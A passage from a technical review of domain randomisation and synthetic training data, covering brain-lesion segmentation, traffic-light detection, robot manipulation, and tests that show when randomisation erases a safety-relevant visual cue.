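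The two faults need different experiments. Researchers can test for a missing class by adding the disease to the maps, even if its brightness is random, and checking whether accuracy improves. To test for an erased cue, they must keep the disease in the maps throughout and change only how its brightness depends on the rest of the scan.

### Disease missing from the maps

Billot and colleagues ran the first kind of experiment on white-matter lesions, which are common in older people. They pasted lesion labels into the training maps half of the time. Leaving these labels out lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points on the two collections of scans from older people and had less effect on the other collections. This supports the missing-class explanation, because including the lesions helped even though their brightness was random. However, the scores measure how well the network outlined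 the anatomy, not whether it found the lesions.

They did not measure accuracy on tumours, which is difficult to do. *FastSurfer-LIT*, which describes a tool for scans with large lesions, notes that no published collection combines lesion outlines with hand-drawn outlines of the whole brain. One earlier team had to rely on expert ratings of 10 patients and on 100 artificial cases made by inserting tumours into scans of healthy brains.

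Tumours also push the surrounding tissue out of place, so nearby healthy structures may have shapes the generator rarely produces. *A comprehensive evaluation of MRI-based radiogenomics and prognosis prediction in glioma* used SynthSeg on patients with brain tumours, but needed a special procedure because of these changes. FreeSurfer's developers now offer separate tools for lesions and tumours. On SynthSeg's official page, Billot directs users whose scans show white-matter lesions to a successor, WMH-SynthSeg. Wu and Prados Carrasco's *mri_TumorSynth* provides another network for tumours. The way the generator works explains why SynthSeg has no tumour class, but how much this reduces accuracy is unknown.

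Missing labels are easier to supply for healthy tissue. When Billot and colleagues applied the method to hearts, their label maps covered only seven regions, so they divided everything else into 3 to 10 more classes based on brightness in the original scans. All seven regions then scored above 0.8 on both MRI and CT.

### Lesions with random brightness

Laso, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes*, provide the most direct evidence that randomisation can erase a cue. They built WMH-SynthSeg, which outlines anatomy and white-matter lesions. They trained one version with fully random lesion brightness and another in which lesions had to be darker than white matter when the white matter was bright, as on T1 scans, and brighter when it was dark, as on FLAIR scans. The label maps for both versions included lesions. The table gives average Dice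 scores on 90 pairs of real T1 and FLAIR scans from five collections.

| Lesion brightness in training | Lesions, T1 | Lesions, FLAIR | Anatomy, T1 | Anatomy, FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Tied to the type of scan | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Tying the brightness to the type of scan raised the lesion scores by 8 points but barely changed the anatomy scores, so the improvement was mostly limited to lesions. It also reduced false positives. In 20 young people who should have had no lesions, the average volume wrongly marked as diseased fell from 1,150 to 950 cubic millimetres.

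Most of the gain probably came from restoring a consistent rule for whether lesions are darker or brighter than white matter, rather than from making lesions easier to see. Where white matter is bright, the rule raises the share of lesions that are darker from about 75%, the same as for any other tissue, to 100%. Its effect on visibility is smaller. Without the rule, two average brightnesses drawn at random between 0 and 255 differ by less than 20 in about 15% of draws, and a lesion that close to the surrounding white matter may disappear in the noise. With the rule, the difference is still that small in about 11% of draws, if the program draws evenly from the allowed values.

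The loss was partial, since the network trained with random lesion brightness still found many lesions. Laso and colleagues do not estimate how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs, but their comparison changes only the lesion's brightness.

### Multiple sclerosis

Newer work on multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves lesions in white matter, takes a different approach. Caselles-Ballester, Martínez-Heras and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLesSeg*, generated 16,875 training examples from the labelled brains of only nine people. They left the direction of the lesions' brightness random but discarded images in which the lesions did not stand out. They measured the difference between white matter (WM) and lesion (ℓ) as

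$$\frac{|\mu_{\text{WM}}-\mu_{\ell}|}{\sigma_{\text{WM}}+\sigma_{\ell}}$$

and kept an image only if this value exceeded the 80th percentile of the values for all pairs of tissues.

The next table gives median Dice scores for lesions. LST-AI was trained on 491 pairs of real T1 and FLAIR scans, and it needs both types.

| Test collection | People | WMH-SynthSeg, FLAIR | TimeLesSeg, FLAIR | TimeLesSeg, T1 and FLAIR | LST-AI, T1 and FLAIR |
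|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital Clínic | 117 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ISBI | 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| MSLesSeg | 75 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| OpenMS | 30 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

TimeLesSeg clearly beat WMH-SynthSeg, and on FLAIR alone it came close to LST-AI on two of the four collections. LST-AI was better on all four when given both types of scan, although the Hospital Clínic comparison is biased towards it because experts made the reference outlines there by correcting LST-AI's output. In a separate clinical trial with 258 patients, TimeLesSeg scored 0.56 from FLAIR alone and LST-AI scored 0.58 from both types, a difference that could be due to chance.

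The results from Caselles-Ballester and colleagues show that adding well-chosen lesions to the generator can work, but they are not evidence for or against an erased cue. They do not establish that visibility matters more than direction either, because TimeLesSeg and WMH-SynthSeg also differ in their networks, label maps and lesion shapes, and the study did not train a version without the visibility rule.

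### Stroke

Chalcroft and colleagues pasted outlines of real strokes into healthy label maps and gave every tissue, including the stroke, a random brightness. They trained one network on 419 real T1 scans, another on generated scans and a third on both. The table gives median Dice scores for the stroke.

| Test scans | People | Real T1 scans only | Generated scans only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
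| T1, same collection as training (ATLAS) | 131 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| T1, another collection (ARC) | 202 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| T2 (ARC) | 229 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| FLAIR (ARC) | 85 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| FLAIR, more recent strokes (ISLES) | 28 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The network trained on real T1 scans found almost no strokes on T2 scans, and training on generated images raised the T2 score to 0.63. On T1 scans, training on generated images worked much worse than training on real ones. A missing class cannot explain that gap, because the generated images contained strokes. Random brightness could explain it, but so could unrealistic texture or edges. No version of the generated images kept the pasted strokes and restored only their usual brightness, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

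Adding real T1 scans to the training data raised accuracy on T1 but cut the T2 score from 0.63 to 0.27. The network may have learned from the real scans that strokes are dark, which is wrong on T2. If so, brightness is a useful cue for strokes only when the network also takes the type of scan into account.

### Generators that keep the cue

Several newer generators tie a lesion's brightness to the type of scan. *PEPSI* (Liu et al., 2024) usually darkens lesions when white matter is brighter than grey matter and brightens them otherwise. *Pathology Randomization for Synthetic Priors and Zero-Shot Detection* (Roberts, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) also generates the lesions, without using outlines from real patients. It places them along nerve tracts, in areas that blood vessels supply, or anywhere in the brain, and can push the surrounding tissue aside as a tumour would. It mixes the brightness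 of the original tissue with that of grey matter or fluid, making the lesion dark or bright to suit the type of scan, and keeps the change large enough to see.

The program also renders each brain with and without the lesion under the same settings, which teaches the network what the healthy tissue would have looked like. Roberts and colleagues tested one network on strokes, tumours, white-matter lesions and a form of brain swelling, and report that it matched or beat detectors trained on real scans of a single type. The main score is an upper bound because they used the test scans to choose the threshold for marking a lesion. The generator both supplies the missing class and preserves the cue, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

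Restricting brightness to physically realistic values helped in one study but not in another. Chalcroft, Crinion and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Agnostic Stroke Lesion Segmentation Using Physics-Constrained Synthetic Data*, allowed only combinations of brightness that MRI physics can produce, and their models found more strokes in unfamiliar scans than models trained with earlier generators. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Generalization in Fetal Brain MRI Segmentation* (2024) reports that, for healthy tissue in fetal brains, broad randomisation beat physical simulation when the test scans were very different from the training data. A possible explanation is that strokes are harder than healthy tissue to recognise by shape and position, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

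All these lesions are patches that differ from the tissue around them. A disease could instead change the brightness of a whole structure and leave its outline intact. SynthSeg learns to ignore that kind of change. This is correct for measuring the structure's size, but anyone who relied on the outline alone would miss the disease. None of these experiments isolated such a case, so there is no direct evidence of how often it would matter in a clinic.

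## How can a lost safety cue go unnoticed, and which tests reveal it?

A model can lose a safety cue while its overall score rises, because few test images depend on that cue. If developers randomise the validation images the same way as the training images, a model that ignores the cue will even score higher than one that uses it. They can detect the loss by changing the cue in test images and updating the correct answer to match, counting how often the model confuses look-alike classes, and testing on enough real images of the hazard.

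### A rising average

In an invented example, 1% of test images show a hazard that only its colour gives away, such as a red warning lamp. Randomising colour in training lowers accuracy on these images from 95% to 50%. It also makes the model more robust in general, which raises accuracy on all the other images by two points. If *q* is the share of hazard images, *g* the gain on the others and *d* the drop on the hazards, the overall score changes by

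$$(1-q)\,g-q\,d=0.99\times 2-0.01\times 45\approx 1.5\ \text{points}.$$

In a test of 10,000 images, the model makes 198 fewer mistakes on ordinary images, but its mistakes on hazards rise from 5 to 50. Its average score still improves because the average gives a missed warning lamp the same weight as a mislabelled tree. The score would improve with any share of hazard images below *g*/(*g* + *d*), or about 4.3%, where *g* is the gain in accuracy on ordinary images and *d* is the loss on hazard images.

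### Test sets that cannot show the loss

Developers usually choose between models by their scores on a validation set, images held back from training. If the program also randomises hue in these images and keeps the old labels, colour is as useless in validation as it was in training. In the earlier two-lamp example, a detector that uses colour would be right on 50% of such images, and one that uses the position of the lit lamp would be right on 95%. A developer would pick the second detector, even though it can only guess on signals with a single lamp. Adding more validation images of the same kind would make this wrong choice look more certain.

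Public benchmarks often fail to reveal the loss because they never require the cue. The robot tasks and street-scene scores, for example, barely depend on colour. Adding visual disturbances to a benchmark does not fix this, and their strength can affect the result. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve robot-control models on simulated household tasks. The models' ranking on familiar tasks largely held on new tasks and in new rooms, but it could change with the level of visual disturbance.

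### Classes that lose while the average gains

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found losses of this kind with ordinary data augmentation. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random cropping, which shows the network a random part of each photograph and keeps the label. They varied the smallest part a crop could keep, from the whole picture down to 8% of it. Allowing tighter crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

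A statistical test found evidence at the 99% level that cropping had failed to help 26 of the 1,000 classes, whereas chance alone should produce no more than about 10. The same test found 7 such classes for a vision transformer and none for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, so the problem was less visible in those designs.

The harm also carried over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues varied the cropping only during the original ImageNet training, but when they reused the networks to recognise 10,000 species, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%. A developer who starts from someone else's pre-trained network could therefore inherit a loss of accuracy whose cause is not in their own training.

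Later work found that faulty labels had made the damage look worse than it was. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored similar networks with labels that accept every plausible answer for a photograph. The 50 worst-affected classes then lost about 1 point of accuracy on average instead of 5. Under the new labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the tightest crops.

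However, some of the harm was real. Even with the better labels, 37 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy. About a tenth of the confusions that Kirichenko and colleagues examined involved unrelated objects, such as bath towels and pillows. With strong cropping, the share of poles that the network labelled as traffic lights rose by 4 points.

They also tested slight random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which are closer to domain randomisation. These raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points but lowered it for many classes, often ones that differ from a similar class in colour or texture. The changes were much milder than the full hue shifts that made a robot confuse red and blue balls.

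Kirichenko and colleagues traced many of the losses to images that cropping had made ambiguous. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Balestriero and colleagues had failed to repair the harmed classes by exempting them from cropping, because exempting wheels leaves the misleading crops of cars unchanged. When Kirichenko and colleagues used gentler crops for the 50 classes that attracted the most new mistakes, accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and the overall average fell by only 0.1 points.

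Likewise, exempting images of red lamps from hue randomisation would not be enough if the program still turned green lamps red and kept their "go" labels.

### What different tests would show

The two-lamp example shows how much the choice of test matters. One hypothetical detector uses only the colour of the lit lamp, and the other uses only its position. As before, colour defines the right answer, and position indicates the same answer in 95% of ordinary images. The table gives each detector's percentage of correct answers.

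| Test images | Reads colour | Reads lamp position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 100 | 95 |
| Random hue, old label | 50 | 95 |
| Grey | 50 | 95 |
| Red and green swapped, signal turned upside down, label updated | 100 | 95 |
| Red and green swapped, signal left upright, label updated | 100 | 5 |
| Signals with a single lamp | 100 | 50 |

The two detectors are hard to tell apart on ordinary photographs. Swapping the signal's colours fully distinguishes them, but only if the signal stays upright, because turning it upside down moves the lit lamp to the position that matches its new colour.

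### Removing the cue

If a model's score stays the same when the cue is gone, either the model ignores the cue or the test images do not require it. The greyscale test on robots left both explanations open. Running the same test on a model trained without randomisation can help distinguish them. If that model also keeps its score, the images probably do not require the cue.

A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because the altered images may just be unfamiliar to the model. Replacing the cue with another plausible value, such as a different lamp colour, partly avoids this problem.

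Developers can also test a planned randomisation before training on it. Balestriero and colleagues gave six pre-trained networks photographs with increasingly tight crops, larger blanked-out patches or stronger colour changes, and measured accuracy for each class separately. Some classes remained recognisable when a crop kept only 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise when it kept about half. Colour changes also affected some classes much more than others. This kind of test takes little compute and can identify the classes that a randomisation range would damage, provided that the pre-trained networks use the cue in question.

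### Changing the cue and the label together

*TigAug*, the tool that recolours traffic lights and updates their labels, is part of a larger set of tests. Let *m*(*i*) be a detector's output for an image *i*, and τ a change to that image. If τ adds rain, the output should stay the same:

$$m(\tau(i))=m(i).$$

If τ turns a red light green, the output should change in the same way as the light:

$$m(\tau(i))=\tau(m(i)).$$

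A model with excessive invariance can pass the rain test but should fail the colour test. Most robustness tests check only that the output stays the same, so a model can pass them even if it ignores information the task requires.

The tool makes twelve kinds of change. Four imitate weather or glare, three imitate camera faults, and five alter the traffic lights by recolouring, moving, adding, rotating or shrinking them. To recolour a light, the tool cuts it out, fills the gap and blends the recoloured light back in. It leaves yellow lights alone.

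The researchers tested four standard detectors on two sets of real driving images, about 46,600 images in total. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, counting each state of a light, such as red or green, as a separate class. On altered images, the score fell by an average of 39.8% of its original value. YOLOv5, one of the better detectors, fell from 0.615 to 0.422 on the larger set. Weather changes lowered scores by 42.6%, camera faults by 41.8%, and changes to the lights by 36.5%.

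The researchers then added a fifth of the altered training images to the original training data and retrained the detectors. Scores on altered test images rose by an average of 67.5%, while scores on the original photographs stayed about the same. Some of this improvement may come from training on the same kind of edits, since the same program altered the training and test images.

A detector loses points if it misses a light, draws a poor box around it or reports the wrong state, so these scores do not separately measure how well it reads colour. Among the twelve changes, average losses ranged from 17.1% for shrinking to 63.9% for rotation, which turns vertical lights into horizontal ones. The loss for recolouring was between these, and some of it may reflect missed lights.

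A stricter version of the test would not flip the recoloured lights, and would count only the lights that the detector had found. A second set of images, with each light cut out and blended back unchanged, would show how many mistakes came from the editing. This check matters because people who inspected the altered images judged an average of 27.9% to be unnatural, and between 32% and 56% for recolouring. Many of the unnatural snow and fog images hid the traffic light completely but kept its label, so the detector was tested on lights that nobody could see.

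### Comparing look-alike classes

The mistakes that a class average hides are visible in a confusion rate, the share of images of class *k* that the model labels as class *l*:

$$\text{CR}_{k\to l}=\frac{\text{images of }k\text{ labelled as }l}{\text{all images of }k}.$$

The two directions of a confusion between classes need separate scores because their consequences differ. Reading a red light as green can cause a crash, while reading green as red usually causes an unnecessary stop. Likewise, labelling pavement as road is more dangerous than the reverse.

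Two classes may be hard to separate with or without randomisation, so a confusion rate needs a baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and checking which confusions are worse in the strongly augmented one. This doubles the training compute, but it distinguishes harm caused by strong augmentation from difficulties the task already had.

A single summary of accuracy across all classes can still hide the loss of a safety cue. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracy across classes, and its method for limiting that increase worked on five datasets. But if one class already scores 40%, another could fall from 95% to 50% without widening the range, so a hazard class needs its own score.

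Some look-alikes are not in the model's list of classes. In the *TigAug* tests, some detectors mistook the rear lights of cars for traffic lights. The paper also cites an incident in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow light and slowed down at highway speed. Such cases are a reason to test for false alarms as well as missed hazards, because a model that relies too heavily on colour can also be dangerous.

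### Real images of the hazard

Only real images can show whether the model recognises the cue as it appears through the camera it will use. A simulated red lamp may be brighter or purer in colour than a real one, so a model could pass tests in the simulator but fail on the road.

The main difficulty is collecting enough images of hazards. If hazards appear in 1% of images, a random test set of 2,000 contains only about 20. A model that makes no mistakes on 20 independent hazard images could still have a true error rate on hazards of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 hazard images without a mistake, or about 30,000 images collected at random. Frames from the same video provide less evidence because they are nearly identical. In practice, a team has to seek out hazard images and score them separately from the random sample.

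Far fewer images are enough to detect a severe drop in accuracy. If accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%, a model will get about 20 of 40 hazard images right instead of 38, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. A small hazard set is therefore worth building even if it is much too small to prove the model is safe.

### Randomisation as a safety argument

Safe behaviour across thousands of randomised simulations does not prove that a model is safe in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives a counterexample in which every simulator is close to reality. The example concerns dynamics (how a robot's actions change its situation), not images.

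A robot chooses once between two actions. Either action can lead to a state that earns a reward but also incurs a safety cost at every later step, or to a state with neither. In the version shown in the table, the safety limit allows a 55% chance of entering the first state.

| Chance of entering the costly state | Bold action | Cautious action |
|---|---|---|
| In every simulator | 55% | 50% |
| In reality | 60% | 55% |

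Training selects the bold action over the cautious one because it earns more reward and just meets the safety limit in simulation. In reality the bold action breaks the limit, and only the cautious one is safe. This can happen however small the gap between simulation and reality is, if the limit is set to match. Adding simulators does not help because they all make the same error.

The problem also appeared on real machines when As and colleagues used ordinary domain randomisation to train controllers for a small race car and a four-legged robot. Both controllers broke their safety limits in the real world, even when they had met them in simulation. The researchers' method adds a penalty during training wherever the randomised simulators give different predictions of what will happen next. With this penalty, both robots stayed within their limits, in five trials with the car and ten with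 the four-legged robot. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the true effect of the gap between simulation and reality, which developers cannot measure without real data.

These results do not show how often randomised images lead to unsafe behaviour. The study's only camera-based test used grey images and changed the dynamics. But the constructed example has a close parallel in vision. If every simulated scene has randomised lamp colours, passing more of these scenes is no evidence that the model can read a real lamp.

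Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, point out that domain randomisation usually relies on being able to test the robot safely in the real world. They instead train several networks to predict how well the robot will do, and compare the predictions on a small set of recorded real data. If the predictions differ too much, the program widens the randomisation and trains again. This check could miss an erased visual cue, because networks trained on the same randomised images might all ignore the same colour and make similar predictions.

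### What the road-vehicle specification asks for

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published by ISO in December 2024, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers the risk of unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate output from an AI component, which would include a detector misreading a red light.

The specification treats training data as part of the safety case and sets out a dataset life cycle that includes safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Other parts cover virtual and physical testing, collecting data from vehicles in use, and retraining. The headings of its clauses on data and testing do not mention synthetic training images or erased cues, but the detailed requirements may still apply to both.

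ISO also lists data quality and completeness among the specification's subjects. A completeness check could easily miss a cue that randomisation has erased, because a randomised dataset may contain thousands of examples of every hazard and still teach the model to ignore the colour that identifies it. A team could catch this in the dataset safety analysis by recording, for each hazard, which visual cue identifies it, how widely the training program varies that cue, and whether the label changes with the cue.

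## How can randomisation be confined to what is irrelevant?

Developers can leave a task-critical feature out of the randomisation, vary it only in ways that real light and materials produce, or update the label whenever the feature changes. All three approaches require someone to identify the feature in advance. Some newer methods use data to choose what to vary, but they can protect a feature only if the data show that it matters.

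### Leaving the cue alone

In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm in simulation on seven tasks, some of which depended on colour. In one, the arm had to stack a red cube on a green cube of the same size. They therefore randomised the textures of the robot, table, walls and floor, but not those of the objects. They shifted each object's colour only slightly, to allow for differences between simulated and real colours.

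They chose the size of the colour shift with a simpler test, in which a network had to locate a red, a green and a yellow cube in 250 real photographs and tell them apart. They retrained the network with different ranges of shift and kept the range that gave the smallest error. Wide ranges made the network confuse the cubes, while very narrow ones left it less able to cope with real colours. The best range changed hue by up to 18 degrees in either direction on the colour wheel.

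Pure red and pure yellow are 60 degrees apart in hue. If a program shifts cubes of these colours independently, their hues can coincide only when the limit on each shift is 30 degrees or more. With a limit of 18 degrees, the hues always stay at least 24 degrees apart. The test could reveal an excessive range because the network had to use colour to pass it.

Garcia and colleagues then trained the arm with the chosen ranges and ran it 20 times on each task in the real world.

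| Randomised in training | Successes in 140 attempts |
|---|---|
| Finished images only (brightness, hue, contrast and similar) | 0 |
| Also the textures of the surroundings | 79 |
| Also lighting and, slightly, object colours | 98 |
| Also camera position, angle and field of view | 125 |

The reported average success rate for the full method is 93%, but the counts for the seven tasks add up to 125 of 140, or 89%.

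For the stacking task, they also trained a version on 150 real demonstrations, which took about four and a half hours to record. Both versions succeeded in all 20 attempts under normal conditions. When the researchers added a patterned tablecloth, the simulator-trained robot still succeeded 20 times, but the robot trained on real demonstrations succeeded only once. Under coloured lights, they succeeded 16 and 14 times, respectively. The simulator-trained robot had learned to tolerate new surroundings and could still tell red from green.

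The robot trials did not include a version with fully randomised object textures, so they do not show how much the exemption helped. Watanabe and colleagues provide better evidence on this. Their robot could choose between coloured balls when training left hue unchanged.

Leaving a feature unrandomised can also make a model depend on the simulator's version of it. The texture losses in the earlier street-scene study addressed this problem.

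### Changing colour as real light does

Randomising colour is safer if the changes match those caused by real lamps and daylight. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to networks that learn from unlabelled photographs. Such a network receives two altered copies of each photograph and learns to represent them the same way, so the alterations determine what it ignores. The standard recipe shifts hue and saturation arbitrarily and turns some copies grey.

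Their replacement starts with a random temperature *T* between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, which covers light from yellowish to bluish. Planck's law gives the strength of the light that an ideal glowing body emits at each wavelength λ:

$$\sigma_T(\lambda)=\frac{2\pi hc^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)}-1\right)},$$

where *h* is Planck's constant, *c* the speed of light and *k* Boltzmann's constant. The program converts this spectrum into a red, a green and a blue value, ρ<sub>R</sub>, ρ<sub>G</sub> and ρ<sub>B</sub>, and multiplies each colour channel of the image by its value:

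$$I'_{c}=\rho_c\,I_c,\qquad c\in\{R,G,B\}.$$

It then adjusts brightness and contrast. Multiplying the colour channels separately tints white and grey surfaces, as a real lamp does, whereas a hue shift leaves them unchanged. The multiplication also cannot turn a pure red pixel green, because the pixel has no green to amplify.

The researchers tested what each network had learned by training a simple classifier on its features. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the classifier received the features of both networks.

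| Test images | Standard colour changes | Realistic light | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 32 × 32 pixels | 30.0 | 42.8 | 51.7 |
| 100 everyday classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 59.9 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| Flowers, 224 × 224 pixels | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| Birds, 224 × 224 pixels | 54.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Vegetables and fruit, 224 × 224 pixels | 67.6 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| Surface textures, 224 × 224 pixels | 71.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
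| Social events, 224 × 224 pixels | 59.9 | 60.0 | 64.1 |

On tiny pictures of flowers, where colour is one of the few clues left, training with realistic light instead of arbitrary colours raised accuracy by almost 13 points. It lowered accuracy on everyday classes by about as much. Zini and colleagues explain that arbitrary colours force a network to match two copies of an image by shape and texture, whereas realistic colours let it match them partly by colour, so it learns less about shape. On larger pictures of flowers, realistic light lowered accuracy, perhaps because shape and texture are then clear enough to identify the flower.

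Most of the gain on tiny flowers came from dropping the arbitrary shifts. A network whose training images varied only in brightness and contrast scored 42.0%, and adding realistic light raised that by less than a percentage point. On everyday classes, however, adding realistic light to the brightness and contrast changes raised accuracy from 31.8% to 47.3%.

Combining the two networks gave the best result on every test. On the larger images, the combination also beat a pair of networks both trained with standard colour changes, so the benefit did not come simply from having more features. But developers must train and run two networks.

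The formula covers only light from glowing bodies, which is never green or purple, so it would do little to prepare a robot for a green or purple spotlight. It also applies one light to the whole picture, and Zini and colleagues suggest adding shadows and secondary light sources. Traffic signals emit their own light, and daylight hardly changes its colour, so tinting the whole image imitates an error in the camera's white balance better than a change in the weather.

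A simulator can recalculate light and materials more fully. Each time a scene restarts, *InstructMove* draws a new colour temperature, tint and intensity for the lamps and picks a plausible finish for each object. Researchers can vary one factor while holding everything else fixed, but *InstructMove* does not report how much the randomisation contributed.

Its real-robot experiment instead compared sources of training data. The robot reached for the right object in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations, 26 after 200 simulated ones, and 34 after 2,000 simulated and 200 real ones. The simulated demonstrations had random lighting and table textures, but they also showed a wider range of objects, which could explain the improvement equally well.

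Even a plausible material can conflict with the task, because some of the benchmark's instructions identify an object by its colour or material. If the program turned a ceramic mug into a metal one, the instruction "pick up the ceramic mug" would no longer refer to it.

### Changing the label with the image

A feature that determines the answer can vary widely if the label changes with it. Kim and colleagues' ReShoot system, which redraws recorded robot demonstrations, changes the written instruction to match the new scene. A vision-language model describes the original scene and changes one attribute, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator then redraws both camera views to match the new description and the outlines in the recorded frames. Finally, the language model rewrites the instruction, so an instruction to pick up a black bowl may become one to pick up a red metal bowl.

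The researchers trained three versions of a robot model for the same number of steps. They tested each version on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, backgrounds, instructions and other conditions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training demonstrations | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 96.9 | 82.3 |
| Half recorded, half redrawn | 96.5 | 85.5 |
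| Redrawn only | 77.0 | 64.3 |

The rise from 82.3% to 85.5% is too large to be plausibly explained by which tasks the researchers sampled, but the gain varied with what changed in the task. Success rose by 22.5 points with new camera positions, 12.1 with image noise and 7 with new backgrounds. It did not improve under new lighting, and it fell most on tasks that varied the instruction. Kim and colleagues attribute that fall to the rewriting, which moved the training instructions away from the benchmark's wording. The same mismatch helps explain why training on redrawn demonstrations alone worked so badly.

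They also ran a real-robot test much like the one with red and blue balls. ReShoot took 43 recordings of an arm picking up a red cube and redrew each with a blue cube and a matching instruction. With both cubes on the table and an instruction to take the blue one, the arm succeeded in 9 of 21 attempts, compared with none after training on the original recordings alone.

Because every instruction in that test named the blue cube, an arm that went to blue objects regardless of the instruction could also have passed. A stricter test would leave the cubes where they are and change only the instruction. With a red cube alone on the table, successes fell from 14 to 10 out of 20 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

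A second robot learned four tasks from 100 recordings of black objects. It failed all 40 attempts with objects of other colours. After ReShoot had redrawn each recording in seven colours, the robot succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts. These tasks did not depend on colour, so ReShoot was removing a shortcut rather than preserving information the robot needed.

### When the generator alters the cue

A simulator's program sets the colour of every object, but a generative model may not produce the colour specified. ReShoot's generator receives only the outlines and the description, so it redraws the entire scene, and the parts of the picture without the edited object changed at least as much as the rest. The language model rewrites the instruction from the edited description without checking the video. If the description specifies a red bowl but the generator paints it orange, the instruction will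 still contain the word "red", and the robot will learn the wrong meaning of the word. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose checking each video before rewriting its instruction.

Driving images carry the same risk. *CLAP* (2026), a study of driving models, used an image editor to add rain or dusk to real frames and kept the car's recorded path as the label. It prompted the editor to leave the road, lane markings and traffic unchanged. If an editor turned a red light green while adding an orange sunset, the label would still show the car stopping, and a model trained on the result would learn to stop at green.

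In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often generators get such details wrong. They had models repaint traffic signs in street photographs and used a text-reading program to check the result. A large general-purpose image model reproduced the text exactly on only 44.2% of signs. Li and colleagues point out that a limit of 10 and a limit of 100 are different rules, and argue that a wrong digit does more harm than generating no image.

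Their own, much smaller model got the text right on 91.1% of signs. It receives the sign's category and number in a fixed format, a standard drawing of the sign in colours measured from the photograph, and a second drawing tilted to match the camera's view. Training also penalises errors in hue and saturation but not in lightness, because the official standard prescribes the colours while lightness changes with the weather. About one sign in eleven still had errors, although the text reader may have caused some of them.

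Human review catches some mistakes. In *FailureGen* (2026), which generates videos of robots failing at tasks, reviewers helped to remove 9.8% of the clips in one collection and 11.2% in another. Explicit editing rules can also prevent errors. *TigAug* swaps red and green on every light in a picture at once, so signals that agreed before still agree. It also converts a stop-left arrow into a go-left arrow.

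For simple cues, a program can read the cue from the finished image and discard the image if the reading doesn't match the label. Li and colleagues' text reader could check speed limits this way, and the short program that reads traffic lights from their pixels could check signals.

### Learning what to preserve

Naming every cue by hand takes time and expertise, so some researchers let a program decide what to vary. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first splits each image into waves, from broad gradients to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase preserves most of an image's outlines, while amplitude carries much of its colour and style.

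The program keeps the phases of a labelled image and mixes its amplitudes *A*<sub>1</sub> with the amplitudes *A*<sub>2</sub> of an image from another place:

$$A_{\text{mix}}(u,v)=\big(1-D(u,v)\big)\,A_1(u,v)+D(u,v)\,A_2(u,v).$$

Here *u* and *v* identify a wave, and *D* sets how strongly the program mixes it. In this version, *D* is one random number for all the waves in the chosen region. The program also blends the pixels of the two images directly, which restores fine detail that the mixing can blur, and then averages the two results.

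In their later method, D-GAP, Wang and colleagues let *D* differ from wave to wave. The program measures how sensitive the network's loss *L* is to each amplitude,

$$G(u,v)=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_1(u,v)}\right|,$$

and mixes the most sensitive waves most strongly. The idea is that a network leans too heavily on patterns peculiar to its training sites, and disturbing those patterns makes it learn others.

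The table shows results on three tasks from Gao and colleagues' study of targeted augmentation. Scores are macro F1 for the camera and microphone tasks, and accuracy in per cent for the hospital task.

| What the program mixes | New cameras | New hospital | New microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 |
| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 |
| Amplitudes only, random strength | 34.2 | 95.3 | 35.1 |
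| Both, random strength for amplitudes | 36.3 | 96.3 | 38.3 |
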